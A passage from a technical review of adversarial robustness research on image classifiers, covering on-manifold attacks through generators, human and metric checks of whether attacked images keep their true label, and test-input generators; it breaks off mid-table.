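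They found a related problem in another defence, which trains one autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder reproduces the image best. The autoencoder trained on one digit reproduced the other poorly with codes of 8 numbers but well with codes of 32. A generator trained on a single class may therefore make images outside that class, which also matters for searches that take the true label from such generators.

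Despite these weaknesses, Chen, Xie and Zhu conclude that Defense-GAN protects about as well as adversarial training. This need not contradict the fall to 3%. Their mean distance of 5.57 is equivalent to about 2.8 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the defence could protect many images from small changes but fail on nearly all of them when larger changes are allowed.

Other defences of this type have fared poorly too. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) groups Defense-GAN with methods that clean up each input before classifying it. These methods are one kind of adaptive defence, which adapts its computation to the input. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports that in this evaluation, most adaptive defences were less robust than claimed and could not compete with networks that stay fixed after training. The adaptive defences also multiplied the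 computation needed to classify an image by at least 2, and in one case by 500.

Projections are hard to test partly because real images lie off the generator's range, so every test mixes inversion errors with the effect of the attack. Chellappa, one of the researchers behind Defense-GAN, later worked with Feizi and other colleagues on a test that avoids this problem. They built On-Manifold ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose images all lie within the range of StyleGAN, a larger GAN. NeurIPS's review of the resulting paper, *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), credits them with solving the evaluation problem but expresses doubt that their new defence works. More recently, *Enhancing the adversarial robustness via manifold projection* moved the projection into training, where an autoencoder pulls attacked images closer to normal ones so that the classifier can learn from them more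 easily.

The evidence for the retrained MNIST classifier's robustness is weaker than the evidence against Defense-GAN. No independent test of that classifier appears to have been published, and Ilyas and colleagues tested it only with PGD. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared PGD with other attacks on MNIST networks under L2 limits. In the worst case, even the stronger of two PGD versions gave an accuracy 50.4% higher than the lowest any attack achieved. At distance 1.5, an ordinary network still classified 16.8% and 10.6% of images correctly under the two PGD versions, compared with 7.8% under the paper's own attack.

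The number of attack steps also matters. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the accuracy of a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network kept falling as L2 attacks received more iterations. That network had been trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, so it may be a harsher case than the one Ilyas and colleagues studied. Even a much stronger standard test can overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) describes a defence that did well against AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, but proved much weaker against an attack designed for that defence.

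The 96.26% is therefore an upper limit on the retrained classifier's true accuracy at that distance. The comparison figure of 91.88% is also an upper limit, so a stronger attack could make the improvement smaller or larger.

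## Fonts and rendered shapes: checking whether the true label changed

Researchers who search a GAN's codes usually assume that the image they find still shows what the original showed. They can test this assumption if a known program draws the images instead, because the program also determines the true label. The true label was also known for the concentric spheres, but nobody can see which sphere a point in 500 dimensions is on. Letters and curves are easier to judge by eye, and a short program can draw them exactly.

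### Letters from a thousand fonts

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduced FONTS, a dataset built from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program takes a letter and a typeface, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letter according to six numbers. With 112 random settings for each letter and typeface, it produced 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Every transformation is differentiable, so a search can follow gradients from the classifier's loss back to the six numbers. The program is an exact generator, and the code of every image (its letter, typeface and six numbers) is known.

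For real images, they had to train generators, using EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces). The generators were VAE-GANs, which are autoencoders that also learn from a second network trained to spot fakes. Each image's code was 10 numbers long. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, so a search that starts from a 5 should find only other 5s.

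With G_y as the generator for class y and ζ as the change to the code, their search problem is:

maximise loss(h(G_y(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every i.

The limit applies to the code, so the search can enforce it by clipping any number that moves too far. The search takes at most 40 steps of Adam, stops as soon as the predicted label changes, and tries five random starting points. It doesn't minimise any distance, so its main result is a success rate, the share of correctly classified images for which it finds an error.

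At the learning rate of 0.005, Adam moves each number by roughly 0.005 per step, or about 0.2 over forty steps. A search that starts at one end of the permitted range therefore can't reach the other end, 0.6 away.

Stutz and colleagues count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it and the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. On FONTS, the search changes the letter's position and shape but not which letter it is. On the other datasets, the label check is only as reliable as the class-specific generators.

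For comparison, they also ran an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. When they projected the resulting FONTS images back onto the program's range, they almost always got the original image back, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They argue that if a well-trained classifier's loss is almost constant along the manifold, the direction in which the loss rises fastest must point away from it.

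Errors on the manifold were much harder to find. The changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, were also easier to interpret. On CelebA, many faces were unrealistic because the generators were not good enough.

### Are on-manifold errors just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, because the data distribution could have produced the same images for the test set. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared each one's test error with the search's success rate. Both fell as the training set grew. The pixel attack's success rate hardly depended on test error, except for adversarially trained classifiers.

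They also trained classifiers on an equal mix of clean images and the errors the search found. On FONTS this lowered the test error considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly vanished on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were poorer. Training on images from random code changes did not have the same effect. When they replaced the learned generators with a search over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of the real image, the benefit returned on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

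This is good evidence that valid on-manifold errors make useful training images. But the success rate differs from test error, which is the share of the data the classifier gets wrong, because the success rate depends on how close those mistakes are to other images. On the spheres, a network that made no mistakes on millions of random samples still had an error close to almost every point.

The link also depends on how far the search may go, as other experiments by the same team show. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, replaced the limit of 0.3 per number with a limit of 0.3 on the Euclidean length of the code change. They also tried a Carlini–Wagner search with a fixed multiplier of 1, a budget of 120 steps and no limit on distance. The ranges below cover all their classifiers and are approximate, because they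 come from the axes of plots:

| Data | Test error | Success with a limit of 0.3 | Success with a penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS, learned generator | up to 60% | up to 40% | 55–70% |
| EMNIST | up to 6% | up to 3% | 50–60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10–20% | up to 10% | 50–70% |

With the limit, the search succeeds less often than the classifier mislabels test images. Without it, the search succeeds about half the time even against the best EMNIST classifiers, and its success rate depends much less on the classifier's accuracy.

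*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a simple model where data come from normally distributed codes. For attacks that preserve the true label, the error rate approaches the ordinary test error as the permitted change shrinks to zero, and approaches 100% as it grows without limit. Stutz and colleagues' claim is therefore most accurate for searches that permit only very small changes.

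### One generator per class or one for all

Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single VAE-GAN for all classes. A search through its codes can turn one digit into another, so they reduced the limit on the change to each number in the code from 0.3 to 0.1. Even so, the true class of some of the resulting EMNIST digits changed.

This removed the benefit of training on the errors. On both FONTS and EMNIST, the classifiers became slightly less accurate than with normal training. The training procedure gives each new image the original's label, so if the search has turned a 4 into a real 9, the classifier learns to label a 9 as a 4. Test error and success rate still fell together, so we can't use that correlation to tell whether a search preserves labels.

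*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives further examples of changes that alter what the image shows. An on-manifold search that started from a 7 and aimed for the label "9" added a circle at the top of the 7. Another search aimed for the label "1" and shortened the 7's horizontal line. These changes were much larger than those made by an attack that left the manifold.

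Separate generators reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kindermans and Staats object that the method treats classes as separate surfaces, although a handwritten 7 and a 1 can be indistinguishable. Even the exact FONTS program has this difficulty. It rotates letters by up to 90 degrees in either direction, so it would still label an H turned on its side as H, although it looks much like an I with serifs.

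Changes in the true label can also make a theoretical argument misleading. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that on some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version of their example, the label y is 1 or −1. One feature equals y 90% of the time, and another follows a normal distribution with mean 3y and standard deviation 1. The attacker may move the second feature by 6. If a point with label 1 has features (−1, 3), the attack moves it to (−1, −3), where label −1 is about 590 million times more probable than label 1. Stutz and colleagues therefore reject it as an adversarial example, since a classifier would be right to change its answer there. They accept that this conclusion depends on how they define an adversarial example.

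### Curves with recomputed labels

Kindermans and Staats did not need separate generators because they recomputed the label from the code. Their program turns the code's 1,200 numbers into a curve, marks 100 points along it and joins them with straight lines. A standard geometry routine then determines the label by checking whether any of the lines cross. The same 100 points determine the 60-by-60-pixel image, so the search can move freely between the two classes and the true label can still be computed.

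The best code attack on Kindermans and Staats's classifier left its accuracy at 94.8%, but a pixel attack lowered it from 98.75% to 12.86% with changes that are very hard to see (a Euclidean distance of 0.15). The error rate was therefore about 94% lower under the code attack (5.2%) than under the pixel attack (87.1%), which they describe as a reduction of over 90%.

Distances in the code and distances in pixels aren't comparable, so the size of this reduction depends partly on the chosen limits. But the limits tried for the code ranged from 0.01875 to 4.8, and 94.8% is the lowest accuracy under any of them. For scale, two random codes are typically about 61 apart.

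Larger code changes did less harm because the search follows the classifier's loss and not the true label. Suppose a curve doesn't cross itself and the search pushes the classifier's output toward "crossing". A small change may produce a near miss that the classifier mislabels, but a larger one may produce a wide loop that does cross, which makes "crossing" the correct label.

As they describe it, the attack runs for 100 steps, and then they recompute the label. It could therefore pass through a curve that the classifier mislabels and end at one it labels correctly. A search that checked the true label at every step and kept the first error would find at least as many errors, so 94.8% is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under attack.

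Kindermans and Staats also asked whether the remaining mistakes were reasonable. They measured how far each code had to move before its true label changed, using a classifier trained on a different family of curves to guide the search, so that it would be less likely to share the first classifier's mistakes. Only 6% of ordinary test curves were within 0.01875 of a true label change, compared with 53% of the curves the first classifier got wrong without any attack. Errors from the code attack fell between these groups and often looked ambiguous. Errors from the pixel attack were no closer to a true label change than ordinary curves, and many were obvious mistakes.

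If pixel attacks work by leaving the manifold, training on images near the manifold should make them less effective. Kindermans and Staats therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to the training images. The noise moves an image by about 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%.

At 120 by 120 pixels, the classifier without noise training reached 99.59% accuracy, and the best code attack lowered this only to 98.62%. The noise defence was slightly weaker at this resolution when the attack could make the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats conclude that a classifier with enough accurately labelled data can avoid most inexcusable mistakes, but they don't expect the noise defence to scale indefinitely.

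### The opposing results

By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than other attacks and that adversarial training does not account for them. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained variational autoencoders that take the class as an input, then searched a limited range of latent codes for the one that gave the highest classifier loss.

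Their ImageNet figures come from the NeurIPS paper *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, by Lin, Lau and colleagues, who built On-Manifold ImageNet. That dataset covers ten broad classes and uses a single StyleGAN for all of them. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly:

| Data | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
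| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | On code attacks | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | On code attacks | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | On code attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |

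For normally trained networks, the code attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by just two percentage points. The evidence that adversarial training misses these errors is much better, since on all three datasets training on pixel attacks gave little protection against code attacks, and vice versa.

Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data are normally distributed. Suppose the images vary with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. A step of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and 100 standard deviations in the second. A pixel attack gains most from directions in which real images hardly vary, so adversarial training concentrates on those directions.

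Because a small code change can move an image far from the original, Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack with a pixel limit. For each class, they found the directions in which its training images vary most and let the attack change the image only along these. They call the results eigenspace adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, an attack along the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 92.14% to 12%. Using the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%, and using all 3,072 directions reduced it to 5.27%.

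They report the same ranking for an adversarially trained network, but their text contradicts this. It gives an accuracy of 58.74% for the 1,000 directions of least variation and 66.43% for the 1,000 of greatest variation, which would make the supposedly off-manifold attack stronger. The two figures may have been swapped.

The eigenspace attack is weak evidence about the manifold because a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images that are not natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that real CIFAR-10 photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. A small change along directions in which images commonly vary probably preserves the true label, but it may not produce a natural photograph.

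### Labels, generators or budgets?

Label changes can't explain much of the MNIST result. Xiao and colleagues did not recheck the labels after their search, but the network trained on code attacks still labelled 96.78% of attacked digits and 98.63% of clean ones correctly. If the search had often turned a 3 into a convincing 8, a network that recognises real 8s should have failed on those images.

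The distance limit is a better explanation. Xiao and colleagues allowed a code change of 1, and both groups' MNIST codes had 10 numbers. If the limit applies to each number separately, the code can move a total distance of up to 3.2, compared with 0.95 under Stutz and colleagues' limit. Two random codes are typically about 4.5 apart. The limit can matter a lot. When Stutz and colleagues removed it and tripled the number of steps on EMNIST, the success rate rose from a few per cent to more than half.

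On CIFAR-10, the generator is the most likely cause of the errors. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't good enough and that even small code changes blurred the images, so they set the limit at 0.1. Their baseline of 91.80% is the accuracy on real photographs, but the fair baseline would be the accuracy on the generator's unaltered copies, because a network trained on sharp photographs may misclassify many blurred copies before any search begins.

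The results of training on the code attacks support this suspicion. Clean accuracy fell from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.26% to 45.21% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On FONTS, where the generator is exact, training on such errors improved accuracy. The generated CIFAR images were therefore probably poor examples of their classes.

The On-Manifold ImageNet result is harder to dismiss. All the images lie within StyleGAN's range, so the baseline accuracy of 74.72% already includes any loss of quality from the generator. Training on the code attacks raised clean accuracy to 78.10%, which suggests that most of the images were still useful examples of their original classes. But nobody checked the labels, and because one generator covers all ten classes, the search can move from one class to another. The fall in accuracy to 0.26% shows that the classifier's answer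 almost never matched the original label after the search, but not how many of the mismatches were errors.

Experiments with rendered objects show that real on-manifold errors can be common too. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about 500,000 computer-generated images of 3D objects. Their search changed the camera or the lighting but never the object, so the true label stayed the same and no learned generator could have caused the errors. Changing the camera's position by an average of only 1.83% caused errors on over 71% of correctly classified images. Changing the lighting by an average of 6.52% caused errors on 42%.

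These classifiers were much less accurate than the one trained on curves. A standard network labelled 75% of ordinary test images correctly, and the best design reached 82%. Stutz and colleagues would expect more on-manifold errors at these error rates, so part of the dispute may come from comparing classifiers that differ in accuracy.

Madan and colleagues also trained networks to separate two simple, non-overlapping distributions. Even networks with over 99% test accuracy had an error near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many training points, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points weren't enough. In 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 of these errors to a training set of 100,000 points didn't help.

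Robustness also depended on the random starting weights. When Madan and colleagues retrained a robust network in 20 dimensions with different starting weights, the search's success rate rose to 99%, whereas drawing a new training set left it at 8%.

The low error rate that Kindermans and Staats found may therefore depend on their unusually large amount of data. They trained on about 55 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and every label was correct. A classifier trained the same way on only 32,768 curves reached 89.35% accuracy. They expect that a classifier trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

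## How people and metrics judge that two images show the same thing

A program that draws letters or curves also supplies their true labels, but a generator trained on photographs does not. Researchers who search such a generator have to ask people about the images, or compute a score that is supposed to agree with people. Papers often merge three questions at this point:

1. Does the new image look real?
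2. Does it look like the original?
3. Does it still belong to the original's class?

Suppose the original is a handwritten 3. A copy covered in faint noise resembles the original and is still a 3, but it doesn't look real. A 3 in different handwriting looks real and is still a 3, but it may not resemble the original much. A neat 8, made by closing the two gaps in the 3, looks real and resembles the original, but it belongs to another class. Whether a change in the classifier's label is an error depends only on whether the new image is still a 3.

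### Letting people decide the class

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Kushman and colleagues dropped the pixel limit and had people answer the third question. They call an image an unrestricted adversarial example if people can label it and the classifier labels it differently. The set of these examples is the error set E without the images that show nothing recognisable.

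Their generator is an ACGAN, which takes a code z and a class s. The search looks for an image of class s that the classifier h assigns to a chosen wrong label t, by minimising L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where:

- L₀ = −log h(t | G(z, s)) is low when the classifier gives the wrong label t a high probability.
- L₁ = (1/m) · Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) is low when the code stays near a random starting code z⁰. Each of the m numbers in the code can move by ε at no cost.
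- L₂ = −log c(s | G(z, s)) is low when a second classifier c still gives the intended label s a high probability.

L₁ keeps the results varied. Without it, the search might return the same image every time. It hardly limits the distance. If the code has 100 numbers and λ₁ is 50, moving one number a full unit beyond the unpenalized range adds 0.5 to the loss, while raising the probability of the wrong label from 1% to 60% lowers it by 4.1. The search can therefore move a long way, so the images it returns are not the nearest errors.

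The second classifier, c, is meant to keep the image in its intended class. Suppose the search targets a 4, and h labels the image "9" while c labels it "4". Either the image is a 4 and h is wrong, or it is a 9 and c is wrong. L₂ is equally low in both cases. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the two classifiers make largely unrelated mistakes, which would make the second case rarer. But c is a neural network that also makes errors, and the search may find them because it follows c's gradient. The ACGAN was also trained to generate digits that c assigns to the intended class, so the generator and c may share errors.

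On MNIST, the search did not use the second classifier, because λ₂ was set to 0. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, still labelled every image the search produced by choosing a class or "N/A", and the majority decided. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

| Classifier under attack | λ₂ | Images in which the majority saw the intended class |
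|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified network | 0 | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified network | 0 | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0 | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 100 | 84.2% |
| CelebA (female or male), adversarially trained | 100 | 91.1% |

These percentages, which Song and colleagues call success rates, measure label preservation, not how often the search fools the classifier. Every image in the table had already fooled its classifier, because a search that fails within its budget of 100 to 500 steps starts again from a new code until it succeeds. A more robust classifier would slow the search without necessarily lowering the percentages. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the second network's certificate, which guarantees that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can fool the network on at most 5.8% of images.

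Agreement was below average when the requested class was 1. The majority saw a 1 in only 48.3% of those images for the first certified network and 57.3% for the second. A generator that is usually accurate can still give results this poor, because the search keeps only images on which the classifier disagrees with the requested class. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class in one of every 100 images, and a classifier mislabels one in 100 of the others. Even with random sampling, only about half of the apparent errors would then be the classifier's. The same problem affects searches such as *ATLAS-AL*, which rely on the requested class alone.

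The classifier's errors on the images that people approved seem to be real. A network with the same design as the adversarially trained MNIST network, but with ordinary training, labelled 95.1% of these images correctly. Not every image was easy to read, though. At least one of the five workers disagreed with the others on roughly half of all the images, depending on the dataset.

Song and colleagues tested realism separately. They showed workers one generated image and one real MNIST digit and asked which was synthetic. Workers chose correctly 76.8% of the time for images that fooled the first certified network and 78.2% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. People could usually tell that the images were not real, even though most had kept their class. Workers did better on images from pixel attacks strong enough to fool the same networks about as often, choosing correctly 92.9%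 and 87.6% of the time.

### What L2 distance and SSIM measure

Asking people is slow, so most searches use a formula to keep the new image close to the original. L2 distance compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, which can give the wrong ranking even on a tiny picture:

```
a 3      the same 3,     an 8
         one pixel right
###.     .###            ###.
..#.     ...#            #.#.
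###.     .###            ###.
..#.     ...#            #.#.
###.     .###            ###.
```

Each # is a pixel with value 1, and each dot is a pixel with value 0. Moving the 3 one pixel to the right changes two pixels in each of the five rows, so the L2 distance is √10, or 3.16. Turning the original 3 into an 8 changes only two pixels, a distance of √2, or 1.41. By this measure, the 8 is less than half as far from the original 3 as the shifted 3 is.

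SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For each window, it multiplies scores for how well the average brightness matches, how well the contrast matches, and how strongly the pixel values correlate. It then averages the products over all windows, and identical images score 1. But the correlation still pairs each pixel with the one in the same place. If the whole grid above is one window, the shifted 3 scores about −0.01 and the 8 scores 0.80, so SSIM also wrongly rates the 8 as more similar to the original 3.

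MS-SSIM, a variant of SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images. This makes the score less dependent on scale, and a one-pixel shift between the original images matters less in the smaller copies.

### How LPIPS works

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out another failure of L2 distance: blurring an image changes its appearance a great deal but its pixel values rather little. Their alternative, LPIPS, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two images. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the calculation for VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With the normalisation that *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) includes, it goes as follows:

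1. Run both images through the network and record its internal values, or activations, at five layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every position in the image.
2. Scale each list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, square the differences and add them up, giving each entry a learned weight.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the five layers.

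Suppose a layer has only two activations per position. At one position, they are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the new one. Scaling to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so both squared differences are 0.04. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this position contributes 0.06.

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of them by showing people a small piece of a photograph and two distorted versions, and asking which version was closer to it. The distortions included blur, noise, small shifts, compression and the flaws that neural networks leave in images. In a separate test, people saw two pieces for a second each and said whether they were the same. LPIPS matched human judgements much better than L2 distance or SSIM did.

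These tests concern the second question, whether one image looks like another. Zhang and colleagues used pieces of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to limit the influence of what the picture showed. In their example, a red circle could be more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, depending on whether the viewer attends to color or shape. People comparing patches of blurred fur aren't deciding whether the animal is still a dog. A low LPIPS score is therefore good evidence that two images look alike, but only indirect evidence that the class is unchanged.

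The network inside LPIPS is usually an image classifier, and such networks have adversarial examples. A search that includes LPIPS in its objective and follows its gradient may therefore lower the score through changes that people would not notice or would not think make the images more similar.

### Why a score for a whole set cannot judge a pair

Many papers also report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A fixed network turns each image into a list of features. FID measures how far apart the two collections are in their average features and in how those features vary together. A low FID means that these statistics are similar.

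FID does not depend on which new image came from which original. If a search started from 1,000 photographs of digits and returned the same photographs in a different order, FID would be zero because the two collections are identical, even if every 3 had been replaced by an 8 and every 8 by a 3.

FID can still give some indication of realism. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, ran a diffusion-based search at different learning rates and asked people how realistic the results looked. The FID ranking agreed well with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.82. This supports using FID to choose search settings, but not to decide whether a particular image is an error.

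Tests in which people try to spot the generated image have a similar limit. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026), 11 experts saw pairs of microscope images, one real and one from a diffusion model. Their accuracy was statistically equivalent to guessing, within a margin of 10 percentage points. The model received an outline of where the filaments should be, but an image could pass this test with its filaments in the wrong place.

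### Small changes that alter the class

Most pixel attacks assume that a small enough change preserves the true label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that alter it. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. Such an image belongs to the error set, but a search that only checks whether the classifier's answer has changed will miss it.

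For example, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier for the concentric spheres that measures a point's length from only 490 of its 500 coordinates. Increasing the magnitude of the other ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, a distance of about 0.70 for a typical point. The correct label is then "outer", but the classifier still answers "inner" because the 490 coordinates it uses haven't changed. A search for label flips along the inner sphere finds nothing, because the length measured from those coordinates never passes the classifier's threshold there. The classifier does have ordinary label-flip errors on the outer sphere.

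For MNIST, they needed no classifier to guide the search. They rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes, then compared them with a test digit. They then changed the test digit to look more like a close match, using one of two methods. One copied only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter, about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

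Forty people labelled a mix of the results and unaltered digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to changes of 0.4 per pixel and to 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

| Permitted change | Method | Images in which people saw a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
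| A few pixels, by any amount | Automatic | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Both papers define an image as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agree on the new digit, but the first two automatic figures probably use a looser rule. Jacobsen and colleagues report in their text that 48 and 14 of 100 images met the 70% threshold, but their table gives 55% and 21%. Tramèr and colleagues repeat the 55 as if it met the threshold, but adding the 34 unchanged images and the 18 without a consensus would bring the total to 107 out of 100. The higher figures may include every image for which the new digit received the most votes.

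Classifiers trained to resist small changes made these errors more often. When people saw a new digit in an image altered automatically by up to 0.4 per pixel, an ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five robust networks agreed between 8% and 27%. Another network was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, including changes that make that label wrong. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, but people agreed with its answers on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the images altered by hand.

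In photographs too, replacing an object can change the L2 distance less than adding noise that is almost impossible to see. Jacobsen and colleagues show a picture of a tennis ball where such noise produces a distance of 24.3 from the original, while replacing the ball with a strawberry produces a distance of only 23.2. The noise covers the whole image and a small object fills only a small part of it, so any dataset with small objects will contain such cases.

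A better distance cannot fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues consider an ideal distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. With that distance and one labelled image per class, anyone could classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled image. Building the distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. This limit applies to LPIPS as much as to L2.

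A search can use an imperfect distance if its limit is small enough that no image within it changes class. For MNIST, the table shows that a limit of 0.3 per pixel is too large. Ordinary pixel attacks at this limit don't necessarily change the class often, because they push towards the classifier's mistakes rather than towards another digit. The risk is greater for a search through a generator that can turn one digit into another.

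### How often people confirm the errors

Software engineers have studied this question more systematically than most researchers who design attacks. They use generated images to test classifiers before release, and an invalid test wastes a developer's time. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five test generators with the help of 220 people. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image can still look unrealistic, as when a heavily edited picture of a dog looks fake but is recognisable as a dog.

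Each tool made 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from the digit 5, and four of the tools made 20 for ImageNet, all starting from "pizza". Two people judged each image, and the study dropped any image whose validity they disagreed about. The three most useful tools to compare are Sinvad, which searches the codes of a generator, Feature Perturbations, which changes the activations inside a generator, and DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels of a real image.

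| Images | Tool | Valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% |

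On MNIST, nearly all the generated images were readable digits, but over 40% no longer showed a 5. On SVHN, the percentages overstate Sinvad's success. People agreed on 74 of its 100 images and judged 67 valid, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. The rest showed other digits, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

Some SVHN images may have lost their label because the original photographs are small and blurry. DLFuzz barely alters an image, yet only half of its valid SVHN images kept their label, so people may have had trouble reading the originals too. The perfect score on ImageNet comes from 20 pictures of pizza. For these, people chose between the expected class, the classifier's answer, "another object" and "no object", which is much easier than picking one of 1,000 labels.

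Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because it lets codes move outside the range seen in training, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps its values within that range. This would explain unrecognisable images better than it would explain clean images of the wrong digit, because codes well inside the range can also produce clean images of the wrong digit.

They also tested two programs that check validity automatically. Both use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's own training data and reject images that it reproduces badly. The programs' results matched people's judgments on 78% of images, but both programs accepted every one of Sinvad's SVHN images, including those that had changed from a 5 to another digit. Because such programs only check whether an image resembles the training data, they can't detect that a realistic 1 used to be a 5.

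Better generators produce more valid images and, to some extent, more images that keep their intended label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models on five datasets, and collected judgements from 364 people. Autoencoders were good enough for MNIST. On harder datasets such as ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid, kept their label and were misclassified. The diffusion model also received a text description of the intended class, so its advantage may come partly from the text.

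Reported rates of label preservation vary widely for diffusion-made images. People who checked 300 ImageNet pictures edited by *DILLEMA* (2025) found that 299 had kept their label. But that sample came from all the edited pictures, and changed labels should be more common among those that a classifier seems to mislabel. For driving scenes, people confirmed that the road was preserved in 98.9% of cases and pedestrians in 84.6%, though the second figure comes from only 13 images.

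Weissl and colleagues asked about realism and class separately, and only for images from searches that try to fool a classifier. Their own search, HyNeA, starts from an image made by a diffusion model and minimises the sum of the pixel distance to that image and a classification loss. They compared it with Mimicry, which mixes the codes of a GAN, and GIFTbench, which mutates the codes of a diffusion model. The people's ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the LPIPS ranges cover three ImageNet classifiers:

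| Search | Kept its label | Realism | People unsure | Mean LPIPS from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
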